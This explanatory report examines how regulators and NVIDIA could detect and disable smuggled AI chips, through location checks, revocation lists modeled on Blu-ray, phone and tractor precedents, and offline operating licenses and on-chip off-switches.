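NVIDIA already offers software that does part of this job. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers with GPUs in several data centers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as a free service that is also available as open source. Customers can use it to see all their GPUs worldwide, monitor their condition and verify their integrity cryptographically. The integrity check presumably uses attestation, which NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support.

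The tool uses communication delays and telemetry (routine server data) to check whether GPUs are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

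On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no start date. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that by November 2025.

NVIDIA describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits, so the customer installs it and collects the evidence. An honest neocloud can use it to show that no GPUs are missing. But because the neocloud controls the servers, a dishonest one can remove the tool, although NVIDIA or BIS could then ask why those GPUs had stopped reporting.

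NVIDIA can enforce the requirement because neoclouds want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US company that sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA had used a similar incentive in that region, where cloud companies had to join a monitoring program to become official partners.

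That incentive doesn't affect someone who buys smuggled GPUs from a trader in Shenzhen, because that buyer has no account with NVIDIA to lose. The program could still make those GPUs easier to trace. If a neocloud's GPUs report from Malaysia for three months and then stop, the neocloud has to explain where they went, even if their new owner never runs the program.

### How much silence reveals

Brass and Aarne say the chips that regulators should regard as suspicious include those that don't report their location and those that have stopped reporting it. Such chips are less suspicious if many lawful chips don't report their location either.

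Suppose that 1,000 exported chips are supposed to answer location checks. Smugglers have diverted 50 of them to closed clusters, and none of those answer. Of the 950 lawful chips, 95 are offline, for instance because their owners air-gap them for security. The probability that a silent chip is diverted is then:

*50 ÷ (50 + 95) ≈ 34%*

Before the check, each chip had a 5% chance of having been diverted, and a failure to answer raises that chance about sevenfold. But almost two-thirds of the silent chips are lawful, so a regulator that punished the owner of every silent chip would mostly punish lawful owners.

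An inspection can clear the lawful owners. If nine in ten of them let an inspector count their offline chips, about 9.5 lawful chips remain unexplained on average:

*50 ÷ (50 + 9.5) ≈ 84%*

The inspectors have not found any diverted chips, but they have made the remaining list much more useful. The proposed Chip Security Act would let air-gapped data centers undergo periodic on-site audits of this kind, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill.

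The result also depends on how common diversion is. The table keeps the other assumptions the same, with a tenth of lawful chips offline and inspectors clearing nine in ten of those.

| Share of all chips diverted | Chance that a silent chip is diverted | The same chance after inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

A chip's failure to answer a location check is therefore much stronger evidence of diversion in a batch sold through a risky middleman than in one sold to a well-known company. IAPS recommends that chip companies try the technology first on chips with a high risk of diversion. For those chips, a given number of inspections would also leave a more reliable list.

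Some lawful chips would also fall silent because they break. At the failure rate Meta recorded, about 77 of the 855 lawful chips online would have a fault within a year. If all of those faults were permanent and nobody accounted for the dead chips, the chance that a silent chip is diverted would fall from 34% to about 23%. Owners would have to report dead chips, and inspectors would have to see the remains. Otherwise, a smuggler could claim that the missing chips had broken.

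Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond to location checks either, because they have no power. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing methods reveal little at this stage. A smuggler who diverts a shipment before installation can blame months of missing responses on the ordinary delays of building a data center.

The calculation also assumes that diverted chips fail inspections. The smugglers who reportedly supplied DeepSeek passed inspection by moving the chips only afterward. Frequent ping checks would make this riskier, because the chips would stop answering soon after the inspectors left. Chips that kept answering from a new place would probably show a different delay. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for such changes, although changes to a data center's network connections can cause them too.

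Copied keys would weaken the method more. If the owners of 25 of the 50 diverted chips used copied keys to answer from an approved location, those 25 would not appear on the list of silent chips, and inspecting only the chips on that list would miss them.

Location checks can give an issuer the information it needs to revoke certificates, since each missing reply is tied to a specific chip and its certificate. But if NVIDIA revoked every chip that did not reply in the example before any inspections, it would revoke almost two lawful chips for each diverted one. After the inspections, it would revoke about one lawful chip for every five diverted ones. Lawful owners could lose customers if they later tried to rent out wrongly revoked chips.

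### Megaspeed's unopened boxes

A physical inspection gave NVIDIA a warning sign about Megaspeed without any cryptography. In December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that NVIDIA staff had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. Some of the equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. NVIDIA's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff inspect some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

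The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Huang dated the decision to June 2025 and said he learned of it only afterward. Senator Mike Rounds noted that Commerce Department investigators had asked for records of sales to Megaspeed the month before. NVIDIA may therefore have acted partly because the government was already looking into its customer. Huang didn't know when NVIDIA had told the department about the decision.

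Megaspeed's reluctance to open the boxes does not prove diversion, since a company might keep them sealed to protect its warranty or a customer's privacy. Huang also testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. A ping check could not have settled whether it was, because a boxed GPU has no power and cannot respond. Someone had to open the boxes, which NVIDIA could not do without Megaspeed's consent.

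NVIDIA could only refuse future orders, although shipping records show that equipment with its chips kept reaching Megaspeed. Refusing orders had no effect on GPUs that Megaspeed already owned, whether they were running in Malaysia, still sealed in boxes or already in China.

With regular location checks, NVIDIA might have learned sooner which of Megaspeed's installed GPUs had stopped responding. It could then have reported them to BIS, revoked their certificates or stopped selling to Megaspeed earlier, but any GPUs in a closed cluster would have kept working. Brass and Aarne mention a stronger response called region locking, in which a chip shuts down if nobody can verify its location. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained why its location couldn't be verified. Either response would require the chip to enforce the restriction itself.

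## How revocation worked for Blu-ray players, phones and tractors

Other industries have tried to shut out devices in other people's possession. The licensing body for Blu-ray encryption revokes players whose secret keys have leaked, and phone networks refuse stolen handsets. In 2022, a Ukrainian dealership reportedly locked farm machines that Russian troops had taken. In each case, either the device had to receive new data or a network had to refuse to connect it.

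### Blu-ray discs that revoked players cannot decrypt

Studios protect Blu-ray movies with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which a licensing body called AACS LA runs. Every player leaves the factory with a set of secret device keys, and every disc carries a media key block, which contains encrypted copies of a key to the movie. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012) specifies how a player uses the two:

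1. The player reads the block from the disc and checks AACS LA's signature.
2. It looks for an entry in the block that applies to its own device keys.
3. It uses its device keys to decrypt the media key in that entry.
4. It uses the media key to unlock the keys that decrypt the movie.

AACS LA revokes a player by issuing a new block, for new discs, in which no entry applies to that player.

The scheme arranges the players at the ends of a branching tree, with a key at each end and at each branching point. A player can derive every key in the tree except those on the path from its own end to the root, so it can derive the other players' keys but not its own. Suppose there are four players, A, B, C and D. To revoke B, AACS LA encrypts the media key with B's key. A, C and D can derive B's key and play the disc, but B can't. If A and B branch from the same point, AACS LA can revoke both by using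 the key at that point instead.

The real tree has room for about 2 billion players. Revoking players scattered across it takes an average of 1.28 entries per player. Each entry is 21 bytes, so a revoked player takes about 27 bytes on average.

A revoked Blu-ray player lacks the key it needs, so no server has to look up its status. Its owner gains nothing by skipping a check, unlike the owner of a diverted chip.

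Revocation's weakness is that it does not change discs already sold. A revoked standalone player can still decrypt every movie its owner bought before the revocation, so the owner loses only the ability to play new discs.

On a PC, playing a new disc can also stop old ones from playing. The disc drive and the playback software are separate, and each checks the other's certificate. New discs carry signed lists of revoked software and revoked drives. The drive must save the newest software list it has verified, and it replaces that list only with one that has a higher version number. ArchWiki, a technical reference for Linux users, warns that once someone plays a newer disc, the drive permanently refuses the software certificates that the disc revokes. Software that relies on those certificates then can't play old discs in that drive either.

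### The revocation of WinDVD's keys

In early 2007, attackers extracted keys from software players, including Corel's WinDVD. AACS LA could have revoked those keys at once, but this would also have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains. All copies of a software player can share the same keys, so AACS LA could not single out the attackers.

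Corel therefore released an update with new keys on April 6. In a notice reproduced in the forum post *Mandatory WinDVD software patch* (matome, 2007), Corel told customers that they would need the update to play new discs and to keep playing the ones they already owned. The lists saved in PC drives may explain why Corel included existing collections. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the old software was cut off when a customer inserted a new disc that blacklisted it.

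The first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due in stores on May 22, about three months after the first player key appeared online. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), one cause of the delay was a license term that gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked.

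By May 17, before the new discs' official release date, the Antiguan company SlySoft had updated its copying program to handle them. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA revoked the others. According to slides from a talk that the Chaos Computer Club hosted later that year, SlySoft was breaking new media key blocks faster than AACS LA could issue them.

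AACS worked well for stopping a known player from decrypting new discs, but it did little to prevent copying, because one unrevoked player was enough to copy a movie for everyone. EFF also pointed out that copies on file-sharing networks contained no blacklists.

### Phones that networks refuse

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit serial number called an IMEI, which it sends to the network when it connects. If the owner reports the phone stolen, the network operator can add the IMEI to a blocklist and refuse to connect the phone. Operators also contribute these numbers to a shared list run by their trade association, the GSMA, so that other networks can refuse to connect the phone too (GSMA, *Mobile devices*).

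As with a revoked certificate, the phone itself doesn't have to do anything. But its owner usually wants a mobile connection, which the operator can withhold.

It is hard to tell how much blocklists have reduced phone theft. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, found no evaluation of their effect on crime, although a shared international list had existed since 1996. In 2006, British operators agreed to block at least 80% of stolen phones and share their identification numbers within 48 hours. The industry did its own evaluation of the agreement and claimed success, but Farrell wanted an independent study.

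Thieves also learned to change the IMEI. Farrell cites an estimate that at least 5%, and perhaps 8%, of phones in use in the UK had altered IMEIs. Networks can catch some of these because the new number often duplicates a lawful phone's. An AI chip's identity is harder to fake than an IMEI because the chip signs its attestation reports with a private key, while a phone just reports a number.

Even a perfectly reliable identity number would not help on networks that don't check the blocklist. According to a 2012 industry count cited by Farrell, all networks were connected to the international database in only eight countries, and some networks were connected in 16 more. Canada and the United States adopted blocklists in 2013, but the main destinations for smuggled phones had little or no blocking.

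### Where London's stolen phones went

More recent evidence comes from London, where victims reported about 80,000 phones stolen in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023. The Metropolitan Police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. The results appear in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a record of testimony to members of Parliament. Police believed that about 75% of stolen phones had gone abroad, including about 28% to Algeria and another 28% to mainland China and Hong Kong. About three-quarters of the exported phones in the sample were back in use. If those shares held for all 80,000 phones:

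*80,000 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45,000 phones in use abroad*

The police told the committee that blocking worked fairly well within the UK, which was probably why most stolen phones went overseas. The GSMA's list covered only about 10% of the world's network operators, with poor coverage in North Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. According to a press report summarized on Slashdot, Chinese operators don't subscribe to the list, and stolen phones sell in China for up to $5,000.

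A stolen phone taken abroad is the closest match to a diverted AI chip. The phone works normally, and although the issuer has published its number, the mobile networks at its destination don't check it. The chip's owner is better off in one respect, because a stolen phone still needs a network that will accept it, while a GPU in a closed cluster needs no outside connection to do its work.

Since October 2023, the London police have asked Apple and Google to refuse stolen phones access to their online services. Both companies serve phones in many countries, so their refusal would also affect phones in places where local operators ignore the blocklist. The companies worried about false reports, and Heise's *London Police and Apple Clash Over Handling of Stolen iPhones* describes isolated cases in which people reported phones stolen in order to disable them. The police answered that Vodafone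 had seen no significant abuse of its own blocking and that a company could always unblock a phone.

In June 2026, London's Metropolitan Police announced an agreement with Apple to share data on stolen phones. A reset iPhone normally has to be activated through Apple before use, but thieves had software that bypassed this step. Apple blocked the software, according to 9to5Mac (2026), and the head of the force said the "vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks had not been reset. Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (2026) reports more cautiously that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated.

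Phone thefts fell by 14,000, or 18%, in the year to May 2026, but Apple's change probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Thefts had already fallen from 81,365 in 2024 to 71,391 in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts phone theft by 10000 offences following year long crackdown* (2026), which attributes the fall to arrests and raids on smuggling networks. The evidence that reset phones became harder to reuse is stronger than the evidence that this reduced theft.

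Unlike a blocklist, Apple's lock also doesn't depend on foreign networks to enforce it, because the phone's functions stay disabled until Apple activates it. NVIDIA's documents describe no equivalent step for a GPU.

### The machines from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. The looting began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seed drill, according to Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled*. CNN's Fylyppov and Lister reported that the machines traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found they could not use any of them because someone had locked them remotely.

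CNN's main source was one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. Other outlets mostly repeated its story, so they add little independent confirmation, and they differ on how many machines were locked. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that "some of the equipment" was disabled. That may be the safer description, because a simple seed drill has much less to lock than a combine.

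Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, reports that the dealership disabled the machines and that someone used their GPS equipment to track them to the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. The command probably traveled over a mobile network, since John Deere fits many of its large machines with modems for tracking and remote diagnosis. It is unclear whether the command arrived before or after the machines left Ukraine.

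The businessman also told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and that they could still make money by selling the combines for parts. It is not publicly known whether anyone got the combines running again. The lock therefore limited the thieves' use of the combines, at least for a time, but did not make the machines worthless.

Remote locking worked because the machines had a receiver that the thieves had not disconnected and a controller that carried out the command. Dion Price, the chief executive of the phone-locking company Trustonic, described similar conditions for phones to the British committee. His company can lock a phone within 30 seconds anywhere in the world if the phone has a mobile or Wi-Fi signal, but London thieves often wrap phones in foil to block the signal. The company also has to register a phone by the time someone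 first switches it on, so it can't add phones already in use.

A GPU has no modem of its own and reaches the internet only through its server, whose owner controls the connection. A lock command could still work if it reached the chip before the chip entered a closed cluster, because cutting the connection afterward would not undo the lock. The chips that smugglers reportedly showed to inspectors abroad might have been reachable at that point, but nobody yet had a reason to lock them.

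### Which route reaches a closed cluster

The table compares how each scheme works with what a closed cluster offers.

| Route | What the user needs from outside | What stops the device | Counterpart for a chip in a closed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content (Blu-ray) | New discs | The player can't derive the key | Encrypted models or new firmware, if the owner wants them |
| Refusal by a network (phones) | A mobile connection | The operator denies service | None for the owner's own work |
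| Command from the maker or dealer (tractors) | Nothing, once the device has received the command | The machine's controller obeys | None if the owner blocks the connection |

Of these, only new content can enter a closed cluster without a live connection, because the owner brings it in. A person can carry a Blu-ray disc into a building with no internet, and the disc's revocation data comes with it. A drive full of model weights or a firmware update could carry revocation data in the same way.

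### Could model weights carry a revocation list?

Suppose a developer attached a signed list of revoked chips to every model it published. A chip that enforced the list would need:

- an identity that the owner cannot change
- the issuer's public key, stored where the owner cannot replace it
- firmware that finds the list, checks its signature and looks for the chip's own identity
- protected memory that survives a power cut and records the newest list version, so that the owner can't go back to an older one
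- a rule that stops the chip from running a model if the list includes the chip or is missing.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs already have a device key and can check NVIDIA's signature on firmware. Storing a chip's revocation status would not take much memory. AACS requires drives to set aside 32 kilobytes because they check other parties' identities, but a chip checking only itself could store a version number and a flag showing whether it is revoked.

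The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A GPU receives weights as arrays of numbers, with instructions for multiplying them. Nothing in those numbers shows whether they came from a published model, so the owner's software could load the weights and leave out the list. To prevent this, the chip would have to refuse any model without an approved signature. Lawful developers would then need a signature for every new model they trained, and probably for each intermediate version they tested.

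Encrypting the weights would avoid this problem, as it does for movies. The developer would publish the model with a key block that every chip except the revoked ones could use. Unlike the key servers in NVIDIA's reference design, this would work in an air-gapped building. It would also take up little space. If an issuer wanted to revoke 466,000 chips, Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled, the block would need about:

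*466,000 × 1.28 × 21 bytes ≈ 12.5 megabytes*

That is about a thousandth of a percent of a one-terabyte model. The chips would need AACS-type secret keys from the factory, and they would have to decrypt the weights internally without letting the owner copy them out. Chips made before such keys were added would also be unable to read the model, whether they were diverted or lawful.

The scheme would also share AACS's main weakness. If someone extracted the weights from one unrevoked chip, every revoked chip could run the copy. And the scheme would protect only the models that developers chose to encrypt, so the owner of a revoked chip could switch to an unencrypted one.

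### Could software carry one?

A revocation list in a driver or library would be easier to deliver, but the owner could remove it, even from closed software, because the software runs on processors the owner controls. The attackers who took WinDVD's keys also controlled the processors it ran on.

Firmware is a better way to deliver a list of revoked chips because the GPU accepts only versions that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA could include the list in each new version and program the firmware to stop running on any listed chip. A revoked chip that received the update would then stop working, even in an air-gapped cluster.

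A cluster's owner could most easily avoid revocation by keeping the old firmware. Blu-ray owners accept new revocation data because it comes with a movie they want to see, but a cluster's owner can usually do without new firmware. The owner could also test each update on one GPU before installing it on the rest, although the test would reveal a revocation only if the revocation list included that GPU. NVIDIA could make old firmware expire, but the chip would then depend on regular renewal rather than on a list.

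Replacement parts might also carry a revocation list into a closed cluster. Blu-ray drives and playback software check each other, and a drive can read a revocation from a disc and apply it to software that never received an update. GPUs could do something similar if each one checked the others before exchanging data with them. A new GPU with a recent list would then reject revoked ones in the same server, and could pass the list on to unrevoked ones. But the older GPUs could still work with each other, and an owner who had bought enough spares before the revocation would not need the new one.

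## Offline licensing: chips that stop unless renewed

Under offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it has an operating license, a small signed file that permits a limited amount of use. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its operator supplies another license. To disable a diverted chip, the issuer doesn't have to send it a list or a command, only withhold the next license. (An operating license is different from the export license that lets a company ship a chip abroad.)

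CNAS and RAND, a research organization, each published versions of the idea in January 2024. Later that year, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gave the first detailed design that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie aimed for the simplest version that might be ready within a year and work on chips already in use.

### How a chip uses a license

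In Petrie's design, a license contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the license itself, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. A regulator signs the license with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The process has five steps:

1. The operator sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves the operator, it signs a license for that chip.
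2. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a license. It checks the signature, confirms that the identity number is its own, and confirms that the license's serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records its serial number, adds the allowed cycles to a meter, and works normally.
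5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 at full speed runs at just under 2 billion cycles a second, so the license would last about six days.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure time in use, which makes them easy to write rules about. They don't show what the chip is doing, but the design only has to turn chips on or off, so he expected it to be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to detect mining. He estimated that a chip maker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

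Other designs measure use differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, which would limit the size of a training run more directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists energy and memory transfers as possible measures. A chip with several meters could compare their readings and cancel its remaining allowance if they didn't match, which would make it harder to cheat by tampering with one meter.

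### Why the design needs secure firmware and memory

Petrie's design depends on three hardware features. The first is **firmware verification**, which checks at startup that the chip maker signed the firmware. Without it, an owner could install firmware that has no meter.

Verification alone would not be enough, because the maker also signed older versions from before the meter existed. **Rollback protection** stops an owner from going back to them. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and that number can only go up. But if the maker ever signs a version with flawed licensing code, any chip that still accepts that version can run it indefinitely. Petrie therefore recommends thorough testing before each release.

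The chip also needs **secure non-volatile memory**, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner cannot rewrite. The chip uses this memory to record which licenses it has already used. If the owner could restore an earlier version of the record, they could reuse one license indefinitely. Signing the record would not prevent this, since the earlier version would also have a valid signature.

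NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 has all these features, but Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free. He thought a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits in its eFuses, tiny switches that the chip can set only once. If each license used one bit, 100 bits would last 100 days with daily licenses, almost two years with weekly ones and more than eight years with monthly ones. Limited memory therefore favors longer licenses, which would also let a diverted chip run longer.

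Petrie also described a version that needs no record of used licenses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, and the regulator signs a license for that number. An old license fails because the number has changed. But the operator has to contact the regulator after every restart.

### Why an air gap does not defeat licensing

The operator of an air-gapped cluster can carry a license into the building on a disk, just as they could a revocation list. Because the chip is default-deny, it will stop if its owner cuts the network connection and brings in no licenses.

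But a front company in Malaysia could request licenses for chips it claimed to be running there, then send the files to a cluster in China where the chips actually were. The signature would show that the regulator had approved the chip, but not where the chip was.

Petrie recognized that smugglers would have to file false applications, and suggested unannounced inspections. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests combining licenses with location verification. A regulator could require networked chips to pass a ping check before each renewal, but an inspector would have to visit chips without a network connection.

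A regulator using licenses therefore still has to find out which chips to refuse, as an issuer does with revocation. Unlike revocation, refusing to renew a license would eventually stop a chip even in a closed cluster.

### How much a diverted cluster could still do

A chip could continue to run until its license ran out, so the regulator has to decide how long each license should last. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that speed, then over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it does:

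*10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^21 operations*

Ten thousand diverted chips, each with a full month's license, could therefore do about 10^25 operations before they stopped. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so the smugglers would have enough time to train one such model.

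Shorter licenses reduce this amount but require more frequent renewal. The table shows both effects for a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

| License length | Most the cluster could do after its last renewal | Licenses needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 × 10^25 operations | About 120,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 operations | About 520,000 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 operations | 3.65 million |

With one-day licenses, smugglers would need about 290,000 H100s to reach the EU threshold before the licenses expired. The regulator's software could easily sign millions of licenses a year. Daily renewal would be harder for a site that had to carry the licenses in by hand.

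An owner could defeat short licenses by saving them up. Petrie's design lets a chip store several licenses so that work doesn't stop between renewals, but a cluster with three unused monthly licenses per chip could do 3 × 10^25 operations. He proposes that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

The figures in the table also leave out the time it takes to discover the diversion. If the regulator kept renewing licenses for 90 days because it didn't know the chips had moved, the cluster could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time, whatever the length of each license. Daily licenses are therefore worth the trouble only if the regulator can detect diversion within days. If it relies on an inspection every three months, monthly licenses would be almost as effective and much easier to manage.

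### Off-switches in the chip's circuits

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats one check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the chip's circuits. Each check, called a security block, would control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. If enough blocks stopped, the chip's results would be useless.

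Each block would generate a random number and send it through the chip's owner to the license issuer. The issuer would reply with a license valid only for that number. After verifying the license's signature, the block would add to its allowance, then subtract one for each operation it permitted. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

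The blocks would take up little room. Petrie estimated that each would need about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the total would be:

*10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%*

In the main version, a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the next license must match a new random number. A chip that smugglers unplug and ship to another country would therefore arrive with no allowance. The amounts in the table would apply only to a cluster that kept running where it was, for example after its owner stopped cooperating with the regulator. In the 2024 design, a chip also loses the rest of its current license when it loses power, but it can still use any other licenses stored in its memory.

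A different approach puts one guard processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a protective enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, describes how such a device could require a license only for certain activities, such as very large training runs. The issuer could revoke the license by declining to renew it. Ansari considers a single guard processor easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but points out that it would be a single point of failure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would also pass through the guard processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

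*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter form, in which a chip runs only jobs that an outside verifier has individually approved. It estimates that this would take two to five years to develop. The verifier might also need to see much of the developer's code to know what it was approving, and a company with valuable trade secrets would be reluctant to allow that.

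### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip can keep running in a limited way after its license expires. In the RAND version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU without a valid license falls back to 1% of its normal performance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also favors restricting a chip that misses a check-in over shutting it down immediately, so that an honest owner who is late can keep working.

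At 1% of normal speed, 10,000 H100s would do the work of 100 and need more than eight years to perform 10^25 operations. Many of the chips would fail before then. A slowdown that large would therefore be almost as effective as a shutdown against anyone training a large model, while a lawful owner could still recover files or finish a small job.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked out how a GPU's circuits could slow the chip down. They restricted the memory system that supplies data to the arithmetic units, rather than interfering with the units themselves. They simulated an A100 running the calculations that large language models use to answer requests, and cut each memory resource to as little as an eighth of normal.

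The best control depended on the task. A model first processes the user's whole prompt, then produces its answer piece by piece. Shrinking the shared cache, a store of data close to the processor cores, slowed the first stage by up to 80% but had almost no effect on the second. Making the cache slower to respond cut performance in the second stage by 80% and hardly affected the first. A regulator would therefore need at least two controls to limit both stages. All four controls that Ma and Forzani selected would require little extra circuitry.

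If 10,000 H100s lost 80% of their speed in training, they could still do 10^25 operations in about five months. Such a slowdown might be appropriate in a dispute with a lawful owner, but it would not be enough to make smuggling pointless.

Ma and Forzani also need a trigger for their controls. They suggest a signed signal from a trusted authority, and acknowledge that someone might try to block it. The owner of a closed cluster could easily block it. An expired license would be a better trigger for such a cluster, because the slowdown would begin when no renewal arrived.

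### What engineers have built

Offline licensing for AI chips remained a proposal in late 2026. In April, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated both off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, which on Ansari's scale means technically plausible but without a working prototype. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described CNAS's operating license as a proposal. Two years earlier, Petrie had thought firmware licensing could be in use within 12 months.

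Parts of the idea exist in commercial products. With Intel On Demand, customers buy licenses to unlock extra features of a chip they already own. This shows a chip maker can issue licenses and design hardware that enforces them. But Intel's customers lose only some optional features if they don't pay, so they have less reason to attack the licensing system than someone whose whole cluster is about to stop.

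The closest working relative is a device that El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It controls a small accelerator, a circuit for multiplying matrices. Normally, the software on the main processor tells the accelerator what to do, and the accelerator runs whatever it receives. El-Hadedy put a gate between them that works as follows:

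1. A separate circuit board approves a job, encrypts its instructions and gives it a sequence number.
2. The software passes the encrypted job to the gate but can't change it without the gate noticing.
3. The gate checks the whole job and accepts it only if its number is higher than that of any job before it.
4. The gate marks the approval as used, then passes the instructions to the accelerator.

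In a test with a language model, the gate, a circuit that enforces one-time approvals, released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job.

The gate would not yet work against the owner of a closed cluster. Resetting the FPGA erases the gate's key and its record of used jobs, so El-Hadedy assumes a trusted person controls the reset. He also excludes physical attacks. An operating license for a diverted chip would have to work without that trusted person, so Petrie's designs need either memory that survives a loss of power or a new random number after each restart.

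### Chips already sold

None of these designs would affect a chip that never receives them. Diverted H100s and Blackwells in closed clusters have firmware with no license check. NVIDIA could write an update that added one, but the owner would have no reason to install it. The same applies to all the chips that smugglers had moved by the end of 2025, a total of 466,000 by Epoch AI's median estimate.

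Petrie suggested three ways to get the update onto lawfully held chips. A government could require it, the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty, or the US could give easier approval for future purchases only to companies that installed it. Owners would then use attestation to prove that their chips had the new firmware and could no longer return to the old version. Like NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement, these incentives work mainly on companies that want warranties and more chips.

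For chips that smugglers have not yet moved, it matters when the license check is installed. CNAS proposed putting early versions of the license on chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. If a chip had the update and rollback protection before it left the factory, a later owner could not simply remove the license check. If smugglers left chips in a declared data center long enough to pass inspection, a regulator would also have time to check that the update was in place.

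New circuits would take longer to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Petrie's 2025 paper cites research showing that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued during development, the world's stock of unlicensed computing power would grow 3.5-fold in 18 months and 28-fold in four years.

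The same growth would then help. If every new chip required a license from some date onward, older chips would provide half of all computing power after 10 months and about 6% after 40. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly argues that secure chips would gradually replace the rest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a scheme can be effective without covering every chip, as long as it covers the new ones.

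This reply is good if the aim is to limit who can train the most advanced models, since that takes more computing power each year, but weaker if the aim is to stop clusters that smugglers have already supplied. Those clusters' share of the world's computing power would shrink, but they could do as much work as before until their chips wore out. Buyers who wanted to avoid licenses might also pay more for older chips, which would encourage smugglers to collect them.

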